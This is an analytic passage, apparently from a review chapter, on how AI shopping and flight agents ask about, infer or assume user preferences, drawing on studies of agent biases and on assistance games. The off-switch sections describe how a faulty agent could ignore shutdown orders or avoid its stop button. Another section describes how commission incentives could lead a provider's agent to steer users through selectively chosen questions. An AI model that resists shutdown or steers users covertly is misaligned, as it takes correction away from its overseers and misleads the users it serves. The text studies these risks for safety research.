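Uncertainty alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava, because an agent that maximises expected utility acts on the average of the possible utility functions, however widely they differ. The researchers therefore made the robot cautious by having it choose the route with the best result under the least favourable utility function.

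The effect of this kind of caution depends on what the agent compares each option with, which the designer has to choose. Suppose the flight agent considers the values 5, 15 and 25 for *w* and picks whichever of the original three flights has the best worst case. If it judges each flight by utility alone, the worst case is always *w* = 25, and it books C. If it instead measures how much better each flight is than A, the worst case for B and C is *w* = 5, and it books A.

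A cautious agent also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold as readily as from lava. They think the agent should ask the designer about such cases. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes another approach, in which the designer writes a separate objective for each of several environments and the agent combines them. For flights, one of those environments would have to include a choice between saving money and saving time for the agent to learn anything about *w*.

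The other limits resemble those of learning from a user's choices. The utility functions the agent considers must include the true one or something close to it. The method assumes that designers make simple, independent mistakes, but real designers may all overlook the same thing. The researchers had not tested it with human designers, and the calculations were already computationally demanding in their small world.

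A further problem for a comparison site is that the method infers what the designer wants. Early shopbots gave better positions to retailers that paid for them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. If a site's owner designs a ranking to earn commission, an agent that interprets it perfectly will learn to earn commission.

### The case for fixed assumptions

Given these difficulties, a designer might reasonably prefer a fixed rule. It takes almost no resources to run, and it works for a first-time visitor who has answered no questions and made no purchases. It also needs no profile of the customer, so it can't reveal one to sellers.

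Much of the trouble with the price rule comes from what it leaves out, and a designer can add what is missing without learning anything about the individual user. The table compares the price rule with a rule that values every traveller's time at £15 an hour.

| Rule | Flights on sale | Flight booked | Loss if *w* = 5 | Loss if *w* = 15 | Loss if *w* = 25 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
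| Cheapest | A, B, C | A | £0 | £10 | £80 | £30 |
| Cheapest | A, B, C, D | D | £35 | £135 | £295 | £155 |
| An hour is worth £15 | With or without D | B | £30 | £0 | £30 | £20 |

If the three kinds of traveller are equally common, the second rule does better on average even before D appears, and adding D makes no difference to it. The rule is still wrong for two travellers in three, and the £15 figure needs some evidence. But using a rough value for an attribute can be much safer than leaving the attribute out.

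Fixed rules are also easy to check. Anyone can see whether a list is in order of price, but a user can't easily tell whether a personalised ranking reflects their own preferences or the site's commissions. This gives regulators a good reason to favour price order. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, decided in 2017 that the comparison sites it accredits should list tariffs by price unless the customer asks for another order. Price order suits energy better than insurance, because the electricity is the same whoever sells it. The Competition and Markets Authority also wants all comparison sites to explain how they rank results and state the assumptions behind them. A designer can do this in one sentence for a fixed rule, but a language model may favour cheap offers without anyone having written that assumption down.

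Telling users how results are ranked helps them less if they never act on it. A traveller who can see that a list is sorted by price can re-sort it by journey time, but many users of comparison sites keep the default order. Sellers can also see the ranking rule, and they have more reason to study it. The airline could design flight D because it knew exactly how the agent would choose.

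## Default assumptions in language-model agents

Anyone who reads a comparison site's code can find the line that sorts offers by price, but an agent built on a language model has no such line. If a traveller asks only for a flight to Madrid on Friday, the agent still has to choose between A, B and C, and its choice implies a value for the traveller's time. Booking B implies that an hour is worth between £12.50 and £17.50, although nobody at the company that built the agent chose that value.

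A language model's default picture of its user comes from training. The model learned from reviews, travel articles and shopping guides, in which some kinds of buyer appear more often than others, and human raters then rewarded the answers they liked. The model uses this picture to fill every gap in the instructions, so the picture works like a prior that nobody wrote down. Shahidi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the model can make reasonable assumptions about things the user never mentioned.

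Agents that rely on such defaults are now sold to the public. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can make purchases through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

Researchers can measure an agent's default assumptions by having it shop and inferring preferences from what it chooses. An agent can use the same method to infer a traveller's preferences from the traveller's choices.

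### Choosing between two products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models shop in a simulated online store. In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to decide which product was better and put it in the basket. Before the agent saw the pages, the researchers' software altered them. It could change a price or add a message under a product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!"

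They ran over 80,000 trials, with ten different messages and sets of 50 product pairs. The prices in a pair differed by up to half the lower price, and the ratings by up to 10 points out of 100. They also recruited 30 people to make 50 choices each from the same pairs.

The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen. Brackets mark results that could easily be due to chance.

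| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price, ratings differ | Lower price, ratings equal | Added message, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | (20.4) | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (1.3) | (0.0) |
| People | (5.0) | (9.4) | not tested | not tested |

When ratings differed, a lower price added between 15 and 34 points for 13 of the 17 models. For people it added 9.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance with so few participants. When ratings were equal, price had a far larger effect on most models, and Llama 4 Maverick chose the cheaper product almost every time. The agents seem to have compared ratings first and used price to break ties.

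In a further test, the researchers varied the size of the differences and found that large ones had little more effect than modest ones. But the right flight depends on those sizes. A traveller who values an hour at £15 should pay £50 to save four hours but refuse to pay £70. An agent that responds to which flight is cheaper and which is faster, but little to the size of the difference, isn't trading one attribute against the other and so has no fixed *w*.

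The comparison with people is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because the differing tastes of thirty people partly cancel out in an average, while a model has one set of tastes however often it runs. If half the participants strongly preferred the cheaper product in every pair and half preferred the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero. Choosing the cheaper of two equally rated products is also reasonable when buying for a stranger. But the contrast does show a drawback of defaults, since travellers differ in how they value an hour and the agent gives them all the same value.

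The effects of messages and order are harder to defend. With ratings and prices equal, a message added 62 points for GPT-4o. The most effective one claimed that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick. Some response to messages is sensible, since a recommendation is information and one of the ten messages was a real two-for-one offer, but a seller can call any product a "best seller". Order also affected the choices, though no user wants an agent to choose by the order of its tabs. GPT-4.1 Nano mostly ignored the messages because it nearly always took whichever product it had viewed first. When ratings were equal, most of the other models leaned towards the second.

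In all these trials the agent knew nothing about its user. Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a short description, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." The agents then chose mainly by the attribute the description mentioned, and the other attributes lost most of their influence. When told that the user valued experts' recommendations, the agents almost always chose the recommended product, with little regard for its price or rating.

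A remark should shift an agent's estimate by a limited amount. Under the assumptions used earlier, hearing that price matters most lowers the average *w* from £15 to £11, so the agent books A. It still rejects flight D, the 20-hour journey for £80, because saving £10 isn't worth another nine hours. An agent that takes the remark to mean that only price matters books D.

### Choosing for a typical person

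In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told their agents that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked them to judge "what would work well for a typical person". The researchers specified that the agents should assume a typical shopper, but left each model to decide what a typical person wants.

The agents saw a page with eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted conditional logit, a choice model with the same form as the Boltzmann model, to the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

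The fitted weights show what each feature was worth to an agent in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's utility, and price subtracted 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The two cancel out when

1.623 × ln(new price / old price) = 1.224

which gives a ratio of about 2.13. A seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore charge 113% more without becoming less attractive to the agent. The table gives the equivalent price rises for other changes, worked out in the same way.

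| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Few people would pay two-thirds more for a product rated 4.6 instead of 4.5. In other respects the defaults were more ordinary. Allouah and colleagues note that the agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in studies of individual brands. This conflicts with the extreme price sensitivity in some of Cherep and colleagues' trials, though the forced choice between two products may explain part of the difference. A "Sponsored" badge reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

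The assumed typical person differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 favoured products in the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row, so a user who had changed nothing would have started getting different products.

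Sellers can also exploit a learned default, although they can't read it as they can a sorting rule. In another experiment, a second AI, told not to invent features, rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents. The rewrite made no significant difference in three-quarters of cases but produced large gains in the rest. One mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. An airline could find out by trial and error which phrases get an agent to book a slow flight, without knowing why they work.

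The experiment had no human shoppers for comparison, and the agents couldn't open product pages for more detail. But the researchers assigned positions and badges at random, so the effects can't be due to better products having better positions.

### Tests from 2026

Newer models have replaced all those tested in the two studies, so the exact figures describe agents that few people would use today. The 2026 evidence only partly shows how newer agents behave.

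Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of sellers' messages more precisely, though mostly on older models such as GPT-4o. They showed an agent two closely matched products, one with a message, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. When prices were the same, each of six kinds of message led the agent to choose the product at least 95% of the time. But a 1.6% price rise cancelled the effect of the weakest message, while cancelling the strongest took a 21.4% rise. On flight A, those rises would be about £1.40 and £19.

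These premiums are much smaller than the 65% to 138% for the "Overall Pick" badge. The badge came from the store, which gives it more authority than a seller's own claim. The products in Buecheler and colleagues' study were also nearly identical, so price differences stood out, whereas the products in the earlier study differed in many ways. An agent's default trade-off between price and a recommendation therefore seems to depend on what else is on offer, which makes it hard to predict from any single test.

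They also point out that an agent that always picks the first product can appear indifferent in such tests. If researchers keep swapping the order of two products, the agent will choose each one half the time.

The bias towards options in certain positions may be fading, or may depend on the task. In the experiments in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models showed little position bias when options appeared in random order, and people showed more. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews work in which smaller and older models had less consistent preferences. But an agent can be consistent and still be wrong about its user, for example if it values every traveller's hour at exactly £15.

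Describing the user in more detail doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose what the user would, either. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, then gave language-model agents descriptions of those people and had them repeat the tasks. The agents were good at predicting whether each person would buy anything, but chose the same product in only about 2% of cases. Near-identical products presumably counted as misses, as they did in CoShop, so the 2% exaggerates the failure. The result still suggests that agents given a description of the user rely heavily on default assumptions.

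### Assumptions that developers write down

Developers also publish instructions on how their models should interpret users. OpenAI revised its version, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that because models now take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

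*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to more information or time to think, and raise the point if it seems useful. For example, it might suggest that someone will regret sending an angry email. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made.

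Anthropic also addresses default assumptions in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to consider the immediate request, read neither too literally nor too freely, and the goal behind it. Claude should also look for standards the person would expect without mentioning them. For instance, someone who asks for help with a program probably doesn't want the answer in a different programming language. Claude should also give weight to the person's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make their own decisions.

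OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in approach than in what they ask of their models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI instructs the model to raise concerns about a user's long-term interest and leave the decision to the user. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement about when concern for someone becomes paternalism.

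Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight and D, a 20-hour journey, is on sale. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent should notice that the traveller might not want such a long journey on reflection, and check. Under Anthropic's guidance, a bearable journey time is the kind of standard people expect without stating it. Either agent should mention the 20 hours before booking.

The guidance is less help when a traveller asks for "something reasonably cheap" and the choice is between A and B. The agent has to decide whether £50 is a reasonable price for four hours. Neither company tells it what an hour is worth, and they couldn't do so for every product and every kind of user. The documents affect when an agent should question its default assumptions about the user, but most of those assumptions still come from training. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's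 document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave its models a more practical test, telling them to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions where appropriate. Its example was an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to clean up a desktop. The flight agent's choice is sensitive to its assumption about *w* when different plausible values of *w* lead to different bookings. This test is similar to the value-of-information calculation but doesn't use numbers.

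Published guidance is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced tests of how well models follow it.

### When the provider earns from sellers

The company that trains an agent may have its own reasons to prefer one default to another. Suppose the airline that sells C pays the agent's provider a commission. The provider could sell more seats on C just by choosing which question the agent asks, even if every recommendation is honest. Assume again that *w* is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 25, and that the agent asks only one question.

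| Question | Who says yes | Booking after yes | Booking after no | Travellers who get C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay £50 to save four hours? | *w* = 15 or 25 | C | A | Two in three |
| Would you pay £70 to save four hours? | *w* = 25 | C | A | One in three |

Each question is worth £16.70 to the average traveller, but the first leads to twice as many bookings on C. The extra bookings come from travellers with *w* = 15, who would be £10 better off on B. An auditor who measured only the average quality of the bookings would find nothing wrong with either question.

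*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of influence in a simulated shop. The platform favors questions about attributes on which a sponsored product does well, and the program that makes the final recommendation has no information about the sponsorship. Even if the user answers truthfully and the program follows the answer, the user may get a worse product because the platform didn't ask about something they valued more. The simulation shows how this could happen, but not whether any company does it or how much it would harm real shoppers.

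The practices companies have documented are milder. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the main assistants in May 2026 and found that they used advertising cautiously and labelled it clearly. ChatGPT, for example, may show advertisements below its answers to users on the free and Go plans. Meta states that it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements. The review found no publicly documented system in which advertisers bid to insert content into the answer itself.

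Labels help only when the influence is an advertisement. If a provider's training moved an agent's default *w* from £15 to £18, the agent would book C instead of B for everyone who gave no instructions, and there would be no advertisement to label. The provider could cause this unintentionally by keeping whichever version of the model brought in more revenue.

A company that builds an agent on another company's model may also influence the default. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's rules let developers direct their own applications within limits set by OpenAI, and let users direct the model within the limits set by both. A travel company that built an agent on OpenAI's model could therefore let its own commercial preferences shape the default.

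People who act for others often have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI, so an assistant could favour an advertiser without telling the user. An assistant bound by this duty would have to disclose the conflict of interest and, if it were serious enough, might have to decline to advise.

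*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that disclosure and better answers may not be enough. The paper deals mainly with providers that profit from engagement, but its reasoning also applies to commissions. Correcting a model's behaviour doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the provider still has the same incentive and controls the next version. The paper's proposed remedies include independent review of how companies train and evaluate their models. For a bias in the default, this seems a better fit than labels, since a reviewer could compare an agent's bookings before and after each update to see whether they had shifted towards sellers who pay commissions.

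### Is a default what the user asked for?

A defender of these agents could reply that people delegate in order to get a sensible default, as Cherep and colleagues concede. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents that make somewhat worse decisions if the agents save them enough effort. For instance, a flight agent that books B by default suits anyone who would pay more than £20 to avoid its questions.

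This is a good argument for having defaults, but it doesn't justify all the ones that researchers found. It's reasonable to guess that a stranger values an hour at £15, but a preference for the top row or the second tab isn't based on any guess about the user. A human assistant's mistakes also affect only a few employers, whereas one model may shop for millions of people. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, some brands of stapler made no sales because every agent assumed that a typical person would want a different one.

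Instructions can also override an agent's defaults. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a particular colour or brand, or set a budget, the latest models they tested almost never chose the wrong product. Telling the agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the models' tendency to recommend sponsored products, except for harmful ones.

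But telling the agents to ignore position made little difference to their position bias, even when they received a plain list of data with no page layout. Cherep and colleagues' switch suggests that an instruction can also overcorrect. A traveller who mentions a tight budget to correct a default that seems too extravagant may end up on the 20-hour flight.

The user also has to know that there is something to correct, and a language-model agent has no equivalent of the button that re-sorts a comparison site's results. Allouah and colleagues' agents had instructions to explain their assumptions. Such an explanation can show how the agent valued the traveller's time, for example by stating that it treated £50 as a fair price for saving four hours. But an agent that favours the top row may not give that as a reason.

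## When to ask, infer or assume

An agent that can draw on all three sources has to decide which to rely on. They differ in how much effort they require from the user and in how their errors can be detected.

| | Declared preferences | Inferred preferences | Designer assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | Time and attention for each answer | Little effort, but some loss of privacy | None |
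| Coverage of new situations | Anything the user can describe | Situations like those the agent has observed | Everything, from the first use |
| Typical error | Overstated sums, omissions, answers that depend on the wording | Mistaking a habit, a temptation or an employer's money for a preference | Treating every user as the same person |
| How the error comes to light | The user rejects the result or contradicts the answer later | Predictions fail when circumstances change | Often only when someone compares results across many users |
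| Who can correct it | The user | The user, if the agent shows its conclusions | The designer |

A traveller who gives a careless answer will probably notice when the agent books the wrong flight. They may never notice a designer's wrong assumption, such as that legroom doesn't matter, because the agent then has no reason to mention legroom.

### The rule for asking

The value of information is the expected gain from acting after an answer instead of acting now, so the agent should ask exactly when that value exceeds the utility lost by asking. Otherwise it should act on its current estimate.

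The agent should take past choices into account before it considers a question, because they require nothing more from the traveller. With equal probabilities for *w* = 5, 15 and 25, asking whether the traveller would pay £50 to save four hours was worth £16.70. After the traveller has booked C once, the same question is worth only about £1.10, because the agent is already fairly sure that the answer is yes. Asking whether the traveller would pay £70 is now worth more, about £3.20, but if the traveller would pay £5 to avoid a question, the agent should choose C without asking.

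The best source can also change as the agent learns. In experiments with a simulated robot, Milli found that demonstrations were the most useful evidence when the robot had little information about the reward function, and that comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

Most elicitation methods ask all their questions before the task begins. *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, by Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, instead treats each question as an action in the plan, with a penalty for annoying the user. In their example, a tour guide can ask whether a tourist likes the outdoors, but the answer matters only if the rest of the tour could include a hill or a park. The planner works out a branching plan in advance and includes a question only if the better choice of sights outweighs the penalty. A flight agent could likewise wait to ask about hotels until it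 knows the traveller is staying overnight.

The rule has a serious weakness. The agent calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs, so an overconfident assumption by the designer can stop it from asking. Suppose the designer has made the agent certain that *w* = 0. The agent then expects to book A, with a utility of −90, whether or not it asks and whatever the traveller answers. Every question about *w* therefore has a value of zero, and the agent never asks one. Past bookings can't correct the assumption either, because no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

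Near-certainty does less damage, but it still makes the agent less likely to ask. If the agent gives *w* = 5 a probability of 98% and the other two values 1% each, it values the £50 question at 80p. A truthful answer would be worth £80 to a traveller whose *w* is 25. Two past bookings of C would change the agent's mind, but the traveller never makes those bookings if the agent books every flight. A designer should therefore give some probability to every plausible value, and let users override the agent without waiting to be asked.

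### When words and behaviour disagree

Suppose the traveller says they wouldn't pay £50 to save four hours, but their last booking was C, which cost £120 more than A and saved eight hours. The agent can estimate *w* from both the answer and the booking. The estimate depends heavily on how the agent explains the booking.

In this example, the three values of *w* start out equally likely, people answer the £50 question wrongly one time in five, and β is 0.05. If an employer paid for the earlier flight, the traveller cared only about the hours.

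| Probability, before the evidence, that an employer paid | Average *w* | Flight to book when the traveller pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £21.60 | C |
| 50% | £13.40 | B |
| 100% | £11.40 | A |

The same answer and the same booking can therefore justify any of the three flights. In the middle case, the most sensible question is who paid for the last trip. Asking it is worth about £6.80, although it isn't about the traveller's preferences.

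Joint estimation can also include the designer's assumptions. Milli had a simulated robot learn from a hand-written objective, physical corrections and comparisons at once. The designer still has to specify how reliable each kind of evidence is, or have the agent estimate it.

The agent should trust the traveller's choices over their stated preferences when they spent their own money, saw the alternatives and made the same trade-off in varied circumstances, especially if the conflicting answer was a hypothetical sum on a sign-up form. It should rely more on what the traveller says than on what they chose when a default, a tempting first result or someone else's money could explain the choices. Stated preferences should also count for more when circumstances have changed. For example, a traveller with a new baby may value a short journey far more than ten years of bookings suggest.

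Better estimates of reliability can't settle every conflict between what users say and what they choose. Suppose a traveller keeps booking the eleven-hour flight but says they want to stop. The bookings may predict the traveller's next choice very well, and the statement may still be an honest account of what they want on reflection. The agent needs a normative assumption to choose between them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. It seems reasonable for the agent to follow the statement, since the traveller may be delegating partly to escape the habit, and to make the booking easy to reverse.

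### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Some services have millions of clicks but very few clear statements of what users value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used such statements to work out what the clicks meant. They studied Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Users could open, click, reply to or ignore a notification, or press a button marked "See less often". The researchers called this button the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

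Even if few people complain, their complaints can help estimate how many notifications were unwanted, including among people who didn't complain. For example, suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on 0.2% of those they reply to. Then about a tenth of the notifications they reply to were unwanted, so a reply indicates value about nine times in ten.

People often have to read a tweet before they know that they dislike it, so they may be more likely to press the button on an unwanted notification after clicking it. Suppose they then press it on 4% of unwanted notifications instead of 2%, and 35% of clicked notifications are unwanted. They would press the button on 1.4% of clicked notifications. A model that still used the 2% rate would estimate that 70% of clicked notifications were unwanted, so clicking would look like a sign of dislike.

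Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that someone valued a notification, given each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model that allows for reading first | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 65% | 32% |
| Watched the video | 77% | 25% |
| Followed the link | 84% | 32% |
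| Replied | 93% | 57% |

The model also learned differences that a designer would struggle to specify by hand. A long session was much stronger evidence that the user valued the notification if they had opened it from their phone's home screen (91%) than if they were already in the app (64%).

These percentages depend on rough assumptions. To estimate how people treat notifications they value, the researchers assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. They checked only whether the results looked plausible, and left comparisons with users' own opinions for later work. The 93% for replies is doubtful, because people who reply in anger may not press the button, and Epstein and colleagues later found that replies were a poor guide to people's values.

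A flight agent could use cancellations as its anchor for interpreting other behaviour. If travellers who linger on a flight's page rarely cancel when the agent books it, lingering probably indicates interest. But an anchor must be a signal that people give for only one reason, and travellers cancel both because they don't want the flight and because a meeting has moved.

### Assistance games

So far the agent has estimated the utility function first and then acted on it. In an assistance game, it does both together. The two players, a person and the agent, receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which only the person knows at the start. For the traveller, θ would be *w*. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward, so it asks, watches or waits when it expects that to lead to better results later.

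*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the person's way of acting is fixed, finding the agent's best behaviour means solving a partially observable Markov decision process, the same model Boutilier used to plan questions.

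Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this framework to study whether an agent would let a person switch it off. An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In their game, a robot can take an action immediately, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot doesn't know the action's utility for the person, *U*. Switching off has a utility of zero.

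A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot an expected utility of E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over its beliefs. Without waiting, the best it can do is the larger of E[*U*] and zero. The result is that

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

so waiting is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative.

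Suppose the flight agent has seen one booking of C and wants to book C again. If the traveller stops it, they will book B themselves. The table shows how much better off the traveller is than they would be with B.

| What the agent does | *w* = 5 | *w* = 15 | *w* = 25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books C at once | −£50 | −£10 | £30 | £18.90 |
| Proposes C and waits | £0 | £0 | £30 | £22.10 |
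| Leaves the booking to the traveller | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Waiting is worth £3.20 more than booking at once. Asking whether the traveller would pay £70 to save four hours is also worth £3.20, because asking permission to book C instead of B amounts to the same question.

An agent certain that *w* = 25 would expect £30 whether it booked at once or waited, so it would have no reason to wait. If the traveller sometimes made mistakes, it would have a reason to book at once. Even the uncertain agent in the table may prefer to book at once if it expects mistakes. For example, if the traveller decides according to the Boltzmann model with β = 0.05, they will wrongly stop a good booking 18% of the time when *w* is 25. Waiting then yields about £17.10 on average, less than the £18.90 from booking at once. If the three values of *w* were equally likely, the agent would still do best to wait, even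 with these mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × (how quickly approval rises with *U*, on average) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The robot has more reason to wait for the person when it is less certain what they want and when they have good judgement. Sometimes it is right not to wait, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. If designers made the robot as uncertain as possible, it would be too unsure of what people want to be useful.

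### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the agent's beliefs about the person are reasonable. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when they aren't, comparing a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best. If the person makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the second robot does better, though only by sometimes disobeying. If the person is perfectly rational, the best robot obeys every order.

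The advantage can disappear if the robot's list of features is incomplete. Suppose an airline offers flight B with extra legroom for £150, and the traveller orders it. If the agent considers only price and hours, no value of *w* makes this better than the ordinary B at £140, so the agent concludes that the traveller has made a mistake and books the cheaper seat. In simulations with ten features, robots missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the obedient robot in the end.

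Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first few orders while checking whether its model could explain each one on its own. If too many orders don't fit the model, the robot assumes that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. With ten trial orders, the test improved results for robots with missing features and didn't worsen them for the others.

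Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this test can fail too. For example, an agent's software might record refundable and non-refundable tickets as the same product. The agent could watch the traveller buy refundable tickets, predict every purchase correctly and pass the test, but then buy non-refundable ones. If the software similarly recorded obeying a shutdown order and ignoring it as the same action, the agent could ignore such orders indefinitely.

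Carey's main example is a programming error. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One time in ten, a sign error makes the agent read the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, enough to make the average result negative however the person gives orders. A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent expects a better result from continuing.

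If the programmers hard-code the agent to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and stop the agent if it does anything else, which raises the average result to 0.9. But this works only if the agent can't avoid situations where the stop button is available. Giving the agent the same reward for stopping as for continuing doesn't reliably fix this, because a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the agent avoid it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, even when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

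The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being about whether this dependence on the agent's own judgement is a strength or a flaw. Later work largely supports Carey's worry. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should under four conditions, but an agent that met all four would rarely need an off switch. The conditions are that the agent has learned what the person values, that it controls whether it shuts down, that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

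*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a rational person and a well-informed agent aren't enough if each knows something the other doesn't. In one example, an agent has file-deletion code that suits either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four cases are equally likely, and the payoffs are as follows.

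| Computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks permission, the user does best to approve only on a computer with the new version, and the average payoff is 1. If the agent runs the old-version code without asking and asks only about the new-version code, the average is 1.75, so always asking is no longer best. The problem disappears if the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, but letting it share only part of that can make it defer less.

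The original result also assumes that asking permission is free. If each interruption costs the traveller £5, that outweighs the £3.20 gain from waiting, so a flight agent that followed the rule for asking would book C without permission.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes taking deference out of this calculation by giving safety its own reward terms, which take absolute priority over the reward for the task. A flight agent built that way would cancel a booking when told to, even if it was sure the traveller was wrong, and could still learn from the cancellation. This seems better for purchases, because obeying a mistaken cancellation usually does little harm, while ignoring a correct one could do a lot.

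### An assistant that builds houses

For years, researchers had tried assistance games only on problems with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out the plan from what the person does and help build it. Each correct change to a block earns one point, and each wrong change loses one.

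A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a separate search program uses those predictions to look ahead and choose the assistant's actions.

The researchers compared it with two assistants trained by imitation, using methods similar to common ways of training language models. The table shows averages from tests with a simulated person.

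| Assistant | Building actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
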